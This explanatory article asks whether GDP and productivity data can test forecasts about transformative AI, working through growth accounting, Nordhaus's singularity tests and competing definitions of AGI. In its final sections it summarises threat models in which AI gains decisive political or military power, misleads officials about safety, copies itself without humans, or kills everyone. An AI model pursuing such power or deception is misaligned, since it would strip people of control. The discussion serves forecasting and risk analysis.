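# Using economic growth data as evidence on AI timelines

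## What a growth test is and the economics it uses

A growth test compares economic data with what a claim about artificial intelligence predicts, in order to raise or lower confidence in the claim. Economists and forecasters run such tests, often informally, when they argue about how soon AI might transform the economy. The data are mostly national statistics: total output, output per hour worked, the split of income between workers and owners of capital, and interest rates.

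The latest AI models can finish complex, hours-long tasks with little human supervision (The Economist, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*), but their effect on output is hard to find. The growth economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that United States growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. On July 1, 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's twelve-indicator tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), showed output growth near its historical average and no decisive evidence of a transformation. Real (inflation-adjusted) gross domestic product then grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*).

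People draw opposite conclusions from this record. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation data in February 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the data*. Slok concluded that, after three years of ChatGPT, AI would probably enhance labor in some sectors rather than replace it in all of them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also proposed judging AI by economic growth. TechRadar's *Satya Nadella says AI is yet to have its Excel moment* describes an interview in which he dismissed self-declared AI milestones and asked for growth of 5% to 10% in the developed world. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues against using growth this way in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He reports hearing that transformative AI cannot be less than five years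 away, because otherwise it would already be adding at least a little to world output. He rejects this reasoning because, he argues, growth comes after the capabilities that cause it, perhaps by several years.

### Capability, impact and measurement

The term "transformative AI" goes back at least to Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where it means AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The working definition here is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

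An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect. A single year summarizes that distribution but leaves out most of what a growth test could bear on. In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the arrival of a general AI system was 2062. By the time of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the median had moved to 2032, and a quarter of the forecasts fell in 2027 or earlier.

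The capability date is when AI systems can do the work in question, and the impact date is the later date when the effect shows up in the economy. A report on AI progress by the foundation Open Philanthropy defines artificial general intelligence by capability, as AI that "could readily perform" all tasks, which doesn't require that anyone has put the system to work yet. Most growth tests look for a growth break, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate of output or productivity above its earlier trend.

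People who argue about AI and growth often treat three questions as one: when AI will be able to do most work, when that ability will show up in economic output, and whether it will show up at all.

Economic impact can lag behind AI capability for several reasons. Firms pay for equipment and reorganization before they see returns, so measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern that a February 2026 Fortune article calls the J-curve. Kokotajlo adds that the first systems with a new ability tend to be expensive; an AI with human-level skill that costs $10,000 per hour of thought would replace few workers. New products also need testing, factories and customers. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarize Ben Jones's argument that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation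 even if AI intelligence were unlimited.

AI's effect might not show up in growth data at all, for two separate reasons. First, the gain may be real but go unrecorded in the statistics. Adair Turner, in *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, expects AI to have a pervasive effect on society but thinks a sustained rise in measured growth is probably a delusion: "The more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, in work that Agrawal and colleagues also summarize, point to free digital goods and better-quality services that GDP misses. Second, the gain itself may be small, because AI speeds up some parts of production while the remaining parts hold back the whole.

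It is easy to confuse these questions. Slok, for example, starts from the absence of an effect in the data and draws a conclusion about what AI will do to labor in the future. That conclusion follows only if AI's effects come after a short lag and are visible in the data, and Slok himself concedes that there may be a J-curve.

### Output, labor and capital

Economists treat output as the result of labor, capital (machines, buildings, software) and technology, which here means how much a given quantity of labor and capital yields. The simplest common form is

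$$Y = Z K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is hours of labor and $Z$ is total factor productivity (TFP). In competitive markets $\alpha$ equals the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, and $1-\alpha$ equals the labor share, the fraction that goes to workers. In growth rates, the same equation becomes the growth accounting identity:

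$$g_Y = g_Z + \alpha g_K + (1-\alpha) g_L$$

In a hypothetical economy with a capital share of one third, capital grows 3% a year, hours worked grow 0.6% and output grows 2.6%. Capital contributes 1.0 percentage point of output growth (a third of 3) and labor contributes 0.4 (two thirds of 0.6). The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth. Nobody observes TFP directly. It is the part of output that measured capital and labor do not account for, so it also includes any errors in measuring them.

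Labor productivity is output per hour worked, and in this economy it grows by 2.6 minus 0.6, or 2.0% a year. If firms start building data centers so fast that capital grows 6% a year, while TFP growth stays at 1.2% and hours grow as before, output growth rises to 3.6% and labor productivity growth to 3.0%. The extra percentage point of labor productivity growth comes from each worker having more equipment, since the economy is getting better at turning inputs into output no faster than before.

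From about mid-1996, during the computer and internet boom, labor productivity accelerated faster than TFP. In May, Fortune (2026) described a similar pattern in the present AI boom. Business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Someone who uses only labor productivity as a growth test could therefore mistake the purchase of AI hardware for the effects of AI.

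### How readily capital replaces labor

The equation above has a built-in assumption about how easily firms can replace labor with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, an elasticity of 2 means firms raise the ratio by about 20%, so their spending on capital rises relative to their spending on labor. An elasticity of 0.5 means they raise it by only about 5%, so their relative spending on capital falls. Economists call capital and labor gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one.

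A warehouse robot that can do everything a picker does is close to the substitute end. In the working-paper version of his article, Jones illustrates the other end with a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person must still decide which matrix to invert. Adding computers does not help much without more people to choose the problems.

The difference matters enormously once capital becomes plentiful. The standard formula with a constant elasticity $\sigma$ is

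$$Y = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Start with output, capital and labor all equal to 1 and a capital share of one third, then let capital grow while labor stays fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when capital is 10 | Output when capital is 100 | Capital share when capital is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 0.5% |
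| 1 | 2.15 | 4.64 | 33% |
| 2 | 2.96 | 16.0 | 83% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never pass 1.5, however many machines the economy builds, because labor limits it. With an elasticity of 2, output has no ceiling. Owners invest part of it in more machines, and output can keep growing without more workers.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023) define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. They put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at one or below. They find that, under almost any standard assumptions, a rise above one brings much faster growth and a falling labor share. That would end two regularities that Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957, a roughly constant growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant labor share. Growth tests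 therefore look at the division of income as well as at output. The elasticity itself is a poor indicator, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves it out of the tracker because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret.

### A higher level or a higher growth rate

The same reasoning applies between tasks. If tasks are complements, automating half of them leaves the other half as what Jones calls weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reports an illustrative calculation from Jones's article: if AI replaced all cognitive labor, and with it half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19%. The constant-elasticity formula gives that figure when the automated half becomes unlimited and the elasticity between the halves is 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double, so the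 19% figure depends on strong complementarity.

A rise of 19% is a one-time gain in the level of output, whereas a growth break is a lasting change in the growth rate. The two are hard to tell apart while they are under way. If an economy that otherwise grows 2% a year gains the 19% evenly over twenty years, it grows about 2.9% a year for those twenty years and then returns to 2%. If its growth instead rises permanently from 2% to 3%, output after twenty years is 22% above the old path, close to the 19%. After fifty years, the permanent rise has put output 63% above the old path, while the one-time gain is still 19%.

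Jones considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but he expects the large gains to come only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) argues that much of the disagreement between the two groups is about those links. The optimists expect large effects within decades or even years, while economists publish models in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. If the economists are right, growth in 2026 should be ordinary, but it may also be ordinary if the optimists are right and the acceleration begins later.

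### When an observation counts

An observation counts against a claim only so far as it was less probable if the claim were true than if it were false. For a claim $H$ and an observation $E$, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio is the last fraction. At one, the observation changes nothing, and the further below one it falls, the more the observation counts against the claim.

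Suppose the United States had no growth break by the end of 2026, and that the probability of this was 0.95 if the claim under test is false. (All the probabilities here are invented.) One forecaster claims that growth will reach 10% in 2028 after several years of gradual acceleration. If that were true, the probability of no break by the end of 2026 might have been 0.2. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, which counts heavily against the claim. Another forecaster claims that AI will be able to do most work in 2028 and that output will respond from 2032. If that were true, the probability of no break might have been 0.93, for a ratio of 0.98. The observation therefore barely counts against the second claim, although both forecasters expect something dramatic in 2028.

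Anyone who would count a growth break as evidence for a claim must also count its absence as at least some evidence against it, though the weights can be very unequal. For the claim of gradual acceleration, a break by 2026 would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16 to 1 in favor, while the absence of one counts about 5 to 1 against.

The argument that Kokotajlo rejects has the same structure as the first forecaster's case. It depends on the premise that AI would visibly raise output in the years before it transforms the economy. He describes a scenario in which slow deployment keeps world growth at 3% a year until much more powerful systems arrive, and growth then jumps to 300% without a period at 30%. If events would unfold that way, ordinary growth at any time before the jump has a likelihood ratio near one. And if Turner is right that large effects never reach measured GDP, the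 ratio from output data stays near one at every date, and forecasters have to use other series or abandon the test.

The 4.3% quarter is weak evidence for the opposite reason, which is that such fast growth is not very improbable without a transformation. The economy had last grown that fast in the third quarter of 2023, and heavy spending on AI equipment can help produce such a quarter whether or not the equipment later does most of the economy's work.

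### The steps of a test

William Nordhaus's 2021 test for an "economic singularity", which the Stanford tracker revises, is an existing model for the procedure. In general, a growth test has these steps:

1. Choose the claim. It needs a definition of the AI or the effect in question, a country or region, and a date, and it must be clear whether the date is one of capability or of impact.
2. Work out what growth should look like in the years before the break if the claim is true, and what it should look like if the claim is false. The length of the lag and the strength of the weak links enter here.
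3. Read the series on which the two cases differ: output and productivity, then the capital share, wages and the prices of capital goods, then interest rates and market prices, which can move on expectations before output does.
4. Separate a break from noise. This requires knowing how often the method would miss a real change and how often it would report one that had not happened.
5. Fix in advance which results would confirm the claim and which would refute it, estimate the likelihood ratio of the result that came in, and change the forecast by that much.

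## Nordhaus's test for an approaching growth break

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, set out the best-known growth test in a September 2015 working paper, which he revised in January 2017 and published in a journal in 2021. He tested whether the United States was approaching what he called a singularity, a point after which progress in computing and AI makes the economy grow ever faster. In all three versions, he concluded that the singularity was not near.

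Cheaper computing alone does not show that economic growth will accelerate. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet productivity grew more slowly at the end of that period than in the 1950s. Production still takes labor, energy and materials, so the effect on the whole economy depends on how readily information can replace them.

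### The demand side

Nordhaus first considers how consumers respond when productivity grows much faster in one sector than elsewhere, making that sector's products relatively cheap. If consumers spend a larger share of their budgets on those products, the fast sector makes up more of the economy and total growth speeds up. If they spend a smaller share, the slow sectors come to dominate and growth falls. William Baumol described this slowdown in the 1960s, and economists call it the cost disease.

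Suppose the elasticity of substitution between computers and other goods is 1.25 and computers get 10% cheaper each year relative to everything else. Spending on computers then grows about 2.5% a year relative to other spending, so a 2.0% share of the budget becomes 2.6% after a decade.

Nordhaus compared changes in prices and spending across 89 categories since 1929 to see which way consumption had shifted. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which he estimates slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information products such as internet and telephone services gained share as a group, but the six categories within it showed no consistent pattern. He counts the test as negative. Even a positive result would have been weaker evidence than it seems, because a shift in demand cannot make the economy grow faster than its fastest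 sector.

### The supply side

Growth without a ceiling can come only from production. Nordhaus's model has two inputs:

$$Y = F(AK, L)$$

$K$ is information capital, $A$ is the amount of work that each unit of it does, and $L$ is labor. The product $AK$ is effective capital. All technological progress enters through $A$, and Nordhaus folds every other input into $L$. People save a constant fraction $s$ of output and invest it in new capital, which wears out at a rate $\delta$. This gives

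$$g_Y = \theta\,(g_A + g_K) + (1-\theta)\,g_L, \qquad g_K = \frac{sY}{K} - \delta$$

where $\theta$ is the capital share. It is the growth accounting identity with technological progress moved inside capital.

With an elasticity of substitution below one, growth in output per person falls toward zero along with the capital share. At exactly one, growth is steady.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one, the capital share rises toward 100%, and output becomes proportional to effective capital, $AK$. Output per machine, $Y/K$, then rises as fast as $A$ does. Because new machines are built from saved output, each existing machine yields more new ones every year. Capital therefore grows faster and faster, and output growth has no upper limit. If $A$ stopped rising, growth would settle at a constant rate, however well machines replaced workers.

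Nordhaus checked this surprising result with a simulation. He held labor constant, let $A$ grow by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth goes off the top of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are also growing 200% a year, even though almost all of the enormous total income goes to the owners of capital. Nordhaus notes that slower growth in effective capital would greatly delay the growth explosion.

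### The six tests and their results

Nordhaus used the model to derive signs that should appear as the economy nears the explosion. The table lists the six supply-side tests from the 2015 version, with figures from the 2017 revision for the tests it kept.

| Series | Prediction | United States data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
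| Capital share of income | Rises toward 100% | Up about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls quickly | Falls slowly, apart from computers | Negative |
| Real capital-output ratio | Rises ever faster | Has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of the capital stock | Rises toward 100% | Rising, most strongly in software and other intellectual property | Positive |
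| Wage growth | Rises | Slowing | Negative |

Together with the demand-side test, five of the seven results were negative.

Nordhaus then used the two series that were trending toward a singularity to estimate how far away it was. He defined the singularity as the time when output growth passes 20% a year. In his simulation, that happens at about the time the capital share passes 80%, so he used 80% as a second marker. He extended the capital share's trend since 2000 in a straight line and found that it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. He also projected information capital's share of the capital stock at its average growth rate for 1960–2012 and found that it would stay below 80% for more than a century.

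The 80% marker suits the capital share better than it suits information capital's share of the capital stock. The model contains only one kind of capital, so it doesn't predict how information capital displaces buildings and trucks. Nordhaus took the number from the first share and applied it to the second.

Nordhaus measures the capital share as all income other than labor compensation, which includes depreciation, mineral royalties and the income of the self-employed. He thinks the measured rise is probably an upper bound on the true rise, and he does not claim that computers caused it.

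### What the revisions changed

In 2017 Nordhaus dropped the tests of capital prices and wage growth and added two others. One directly examines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, the assumption on which the model depends. He called the result ambiguous. Estimates in the earlier studies he reviews range from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25 for a worldwide sample. His own estimate for American business from 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if technology has favored neither capital nor labor, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias toward one of them. The capital share can rise because capital replaces labor easily or because technology has shifted in capital's favor, and the data do not distinguish between these explanations.

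Nordhaus finds elasticities above one for information capital alone over the whole period from 1929 to 2015, but an elasticity of only 0.6 for computers between 2000 and 2015.

The other new test concerns mismeasurement. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that productivity was exploding and that the statistics missed it. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians underrate the improvement in computers that firms buy, the missing progress should turn up as unexplained productivity growth in the industries that use them. For example, an airline with better computers than the records show would seem to produce more flights from the same inputs. In American industries from 1987 to 2014, he found very fast growth, 8% a year, in computer and electronics manufacturing but no general acceleration elsewhere, so he counted this test as negative too.

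This check misses information products that consumers buy directly, since no industry uses them as inputs. Nordhaus puts those purchases at about 2.5% of GDP and supposes, as an upper bound, that the statistics understate their productivity growth by 10% a year. He concludes that total productivity growth would be understated by 0.025% a year, but 2.5% of 10% is 0.25%, a quarter of the 1.0% productivity growth he reports for 2000–14. Even so, correcting an error of that size would not turn the slowdown since the 1950s into explosive growth.

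In 2017, two of the six results were weakly positive and the rest were negative or ambiguous. Nordhaus published the final version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists six indicators from that article, which it then revised for its own tracker, and the original six match those of 2017. Nordhaus's conclusion also stayed the same. In the introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he calls it "tentative" and says that the tests can give early warning of a singularity.

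### What ordinary growth implies about the date

To estimate how early the warning would come, the run below starts the model from conditions that resemble a normal economy. Information capital initially receives 15% of income and grows as fast as output, and it depreciates at 5% a year. As in Nordhaus's simulation, labor is constant, $A$ grows 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. The starting values are illustrative, and Nordhaus may have used others.

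| Year | Output growth per year | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 15% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 22% |
| 40 | 4.3% | 32% |
| 60 | 7.1% | 46% |
| 80 | 13% | 63% |
| 92 | 20% | 75% |

Growth takes 25 years to reach 3%. An economist who read the productivity figures in year 10 would see growth of 2.2% and could not distinguish this economy from one that will grow about 2% forever. A negative productivity test therefore cannot distinguish an explosion late in the century from no explosion.

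Growth of 2% a year does count against an early growth break, as long as nothing in the model changes. In this run, growth takes more than fifty years to rise from 4% to 20%. An economy still growing at 2% would be most of a century away from the break, which is roughly what Nordhaus concluded.

But this is a strong condition, because the model holds the elasticity and the rate of progress fixed, and a forecaster who expects AI to do most human work within a few years is predicting that at least one of them will jump. Past growth reflects their values before any such jump, so the productivity test can show that no jump had happened by 2015, but it provides little evidence about whether one would happen in 2030.

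### Extrapolating the capital share

The dates around 2100 do not come from running the model forward. Nordhaus drew a straight line through the capital share and read off where it met 80%. The model implies a different path. With the constant-elasticity formula, the ratio of the capital share to the labor share is

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{AK}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

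where $a$ is a constant. An equation of this form appears in an appendix to the 2017 revision, where Nordhaus uses it to estimate the elasticity. It also says how fast the shares should move: their ratio grows at $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker.

If the capital share starts at 40%, close to the American figure in Nordhaus's data, the labor share is 60% and the ratio of capital's share to labor's is two thirds. At a capital share of 80%, the ratio is 4, six times as high. With an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital per worker has to increase by a factor of $6^5$, or 7,776. That takes about 69 years if it grows 13% a year (10% from better technology and 3% from more machines per worker). It takes about 17 years at 53% a year, the figure Nordhaus gives for the falling cost of computation. Both calculations assume continuous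 compounding and a constant growth rate.

The straight line itself does little harm. At a 40% share, a rise of 0.47 points a year means that the ratio grows about 2% a year. If the ratio went on growing at that rate, the capital share would need about 91 years to reach 80%, compared with 85 on the straight line. The date is fragile because it depends on the pace staying the same, and the equation shows how much a change in pace or in the elasticity would matter:

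| | Effective capital per worker grows 5% a year | 13% a year | 53% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from 40% to 80%, elasticity 1.1 | 394 | 152 | 37 |
| Years from 40% to 80%, elasticity 1.25 | 179 | 69 | 17 |
| Years from 40% to 80%, elasticity 2 | 72 | 28 | 7 |
| Growth in output per worker at the start | 2% | 5% | 21% |

The last row follows from the growth equation, in which output per worker grows at the capital share times the growth rate of effective capital per worker. This row limits what anyone can conclude from the 17-year example. An economy with a 40% capital share and effective capital growing 53% a year would pass Nordhaus's 20% growth marker immediately, well before the capital share reached 80%. The American economy of 2015 was very different. Of the three columns, the one with 5% growth is closest to its productivity record, and the waits there are even longer than Nordhaus's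 unless the elasticity is high.

But computing is a small part of the capital stock, so it can grow very fast without noticeably raising overall growth at first. Suppose information capital earns 4% of income (an invented figure), its effective quantity per worker grows 53% a year, and the elasticity is again 1.25. Information capital then adds 2.1 percentage points to growth at the start, which looks ordinary. After about nine years, its share of income is 10% and it adds 5.3 points, and after about 25 years it adds 20 points.

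So Nordhaus's elasticity, combined with his figure for computing, can take an economy from normal growth to his singularity within a generation. But computing costs fell at that rate for seven decades, so growth should already have taken off, and it did not. The elasticity of 0.6 for computers suggests a reason. After 2000, as computers got cheaper, firms put a smaller share of their capital into them. Someone who expects a different outcome from AI has to explain why AI will replace other inputs more readily than earlier computers did. One plausible explanation is that AI can take over whole tasks that earlier software only helped people do, but data up to 2015 cannot confirm this.

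In the model, output also responds immediately when growth in effective capital speeds up. If real adoption takes years, the productivity test is somewhat weaker evidence, even about the present.

### How others read the result

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written his own model of growth with intelligent machines, took the paper as a challenge to people who expect a singularity. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he counts four of the six supply-side predictions as rejected because the best estimates have the opposite sign. He adds that the best estimates put the elasticity between capital and labor below one, in which case the model would not produce explosive growth. He accepts that other singularity models are possible and asks whether anyone can produce a simple, concrete one that fits the data better.

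Hanson treats the negative results as evidence against the model, whereas Nordhaus uses the model to estimate a date. The first use undermines the second. If four of the model's six predictions fail, there is little reason to trust the markers it supplies for the other two, and "around 2100" is just the date when a trend line crosses a number of doubtful meaning. Someone who rejects the model should also reject its dates, whether early or late.

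The count of four overstates the breadth of the rejection, because some of the tests overlap. In the model with constant labor, wages grow at $1/\sigma$ times the rate of output, or 80% as fast when the elasticity is 1.25, so the wage test largely repeats the productivity test. Wages and output per hour can diverge in practice, so the wage data add some information, but a slowdown in productivity will usually make both tests negative. Nordhaus removed the wage test in 2017, which eliminated some of this double counting.

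The capital-output test is also doubtful because it depends on how capital is measured. Nordhaus predicts a rising ratio when capital is measured in efficiency units, so that a machine twice as good counts as two. But if the statistics capture only part of the improvement, the measured ratio could fall as a growth explosion approaches, because each recorded unit of capital produces more and more output. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left this indicator out of its tracker because the ratio could move in either direction.

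In an online discussion of the article among people who forecast AI, one commenter took the results to show that productivity is not accelerating and that the trends in capital and computing fit a singularity only on a scale of a century or more. Based on economic arguments like these alone, he would have put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below one half, while keeping a meaningful probability on one arriving soon. He also thought that acceleration tends to persist, so stagnation makes further stagnation more likely, and guessed that this alone would delay a singularity by at least 20 to 40 years.

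Another commenter read Nordhaus as giving a singularity before 2100 a chance of no more than about 10%, but Nordhaus states no probability. His tests give a sign and a date, and converting those into a probability requires a likelihood ratio, which he doesn't provide. If a singularity were close, his data would have been very unlikely under a model with fixed parameters, but quite likely if AI can change the parameters suddenly, in which case the results should barely change a forecast.

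The participants also compared the article with David Roodman's model, which extrapolates from the long history of world output and includes random shocks. Nordhaus's approach uses more economic theory and a shorter stretch of data. One participant wondered whether it was more trustworthy, and two others saw no reason to think it inherently was.

Despite the weakness of the dates, the tests have advantages over just observing that GDP looks normal. Nordhaus predicted the direction in which each series should move, so later data can prove him wrong. He also used several series, which makes it harder to mistake a single good or bad decade for a trend. In the model, the capital share changes along with growth, so faster growth without any change in income shares would be a reason to look for a cause other than machines replacing workers.

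Two of his series are also largely unaffected by the failure of official prices to capture improvements in quality. The capital share and information capital's share of the capital stock, when capital is valued at current cost, are both ratios of dollar amounts, so neither requires an estimate of how much better this year's computer is than last year's. These are the two series that moved in the direction of a singularity, which gives some support to the suspicion that productivity statistics hide the effect of AI. But both moved slowly, and errors in the price indexes cannot explain why.

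## Choosing the claim about AI to be tested

Nordhaus tested for a single event, growth in output of more than 20% a year. People who say that transformative AI is near often mean other events, such as AI that can do most office work or AI that humans can no longer control. Ordinary growth is strong evidence that some of these events are not near, but very weak evidence about others.

Two people who both forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028 may expect very different GDP in 2029. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says she suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to change the physical world. She writes that some people expect AGI only to keep growth at 2% for a while longer, or to add half a percentage point.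 She also thinks that people with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, are more likely to mean a milder version of AGI.

### Definitions by growth

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. The factor comes from the Industrial Revolution, when growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. World output now grows 2–3% a year, so transformative AI in her sense would raise growth to 20–30%. The world economy would then double every three or four years instead of every 25 or so.

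Cotra's full definition, which Kokotajlo quotes, requires that the software be able to cause this acceleration if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. The date is therefore a capability date, because software could meet the definition while still in a laboratory, with the world economy growing at 3%. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson omits the condition and restates Cotra's definition as AI that drives world output to grow about 20% to 30% a year. His version gives an impact date, when growth actually accelerates. Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean world output growing at about 30% a year.

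Neither definition restricts what growth does in the years before the date. For those years, forecasters often use a criterion that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 to distinguish slow from fast "takeoff", the passage from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes him as saying that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in eight years requires 9%.

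The criterion specifies the order of events but not their dates, so it can't be tested until someone adds a date. Suppose the first one-year doubling happens in 2035. In a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling must then begin by the start of 2031 and be complete by the end of 2034. Output would also at least double over 2034 and 2035 together (assuming it doesn't shrink in 2034), so an eight-year doubling must begin by the start of 2026 and be complete by the end of 2033. The world economy could still grow 3% a year through 2028 if it then averaged 13% a year from 2029 to 2033. That change would be abrupt, but the takeoff would still be slow by Christiano's criterion.

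### Definitions by capability

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a dispute over whether Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent Anthropic model, already met this definition. The policy writer Dean Ball thought it basically did. Cotra disagreed because the model still couldn't do some useful cognitive work, such as running a profitable vending machine. If Ball was right, AGI arrived without a growth break, so we shouldn't expect GDP to reveal its arrival.

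A graded definition avoids some of this vagueness. Open Philanthropy measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020, and treats takeoff as the time this share takes to rise from 20% to 100%. This definition covers the years before full automation, when AI can already do at least a fifth of cognitive work by value. Whether that ability affects output depends on how much of the work firms give to AI.

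Cotra prefers another milestone, a self-sufficient population of AI systems that could keep running and copying themselves if every human died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. It would need robots that maintain power plants, mine materials and make chips, so AI that has the necessary abilities but lacks this equipment does not qualify. Building the equipment should have a visible effect on investment and industrial output. But Cotra expects the AI industry to automate itself faster than the rest of the economy, which would lag by a couple of years at most, so the effect could be concentrated in a few industries.

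The narrowest capability claim is that AI will fully automate AI research and development. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering (SWE) from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%.

None of these milestones guarantees explosive growth. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection*, two participants estimated the chance of explosive growth if AI automated most human work. One put it at 65%. The other put it at 10% to 20%, though he thought growth would very likely pick up somewhat once AI spread through the economy. On his estimate, a test based only on 30% growth would probably fail to detect even very capable and widely used AI, so the size of the change in growth matters as much as its date.

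### Whether growth accelerates before the decisive events

Kokotajlo objects to growth as a measure even for people who have chosen their claim carefully. What matters for AI risk, he argues, is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. Certain AI capabilities will accelerate growth after some lag, and certain capabilities will bring about the point of no return after some lag. These may be different capabilities with different lags. In symbols, growth accelerates first only if

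$$t_g + \ell_g < t_d + \ell_d$$

where $t_g$ is the date when AI gains the abilities that speed up growth and $\ell_g$ is the time they take to do so, while $t_d$ and $\ell_d$ are the corresponding date and lag for the point of no return. If AI gains the growth-raising abilities in 2027 but needs six years to affect output, growth accelerates in 2033. If AI gains decisive political or military abilities in 2030 and needs one year to use them, the point of no return comes in 2031, after a decade of ordinary GDP figures. (These dates are invented.)

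Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the lag before the point of no return might be shorter. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day could guide a political faction, even though it would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Persuading officials that a safety method worked could be quicker than building factories. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market, so the economy would barely benefit from it. He claims only that this order of events is reasonably likely.

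Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to follow its ancient trend, and growth really picked up only around 1850. A commenter on the essay replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. A growth test should therefore look first at the countries that lead in AI, where an acceleration would probably begin.

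Christiano thinks growth will accelerate before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, because someone will first build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he expected that in that scenario Google alone would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI research, chip manufacturing would expand hugely, valuations of AI companies would soar, and revenues would probably be in the trillions.

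Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, thinks world output will stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. He rejects the assumption that a slightly worse technology has only a slightly smaller effect, and points out that no company with 95% of Amazon's ideas has 10% of its market value. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to block most of the gains from early AI. Flawless machine translation, for example, would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration.

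Kokotajlo considers the objection that AI could be economically useful in many more ways than it could cause a point of no return, so some growth should come first. He replies that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate, say, 30% of human tasks, and that AI this capable could plausibly also cause a point of no return.

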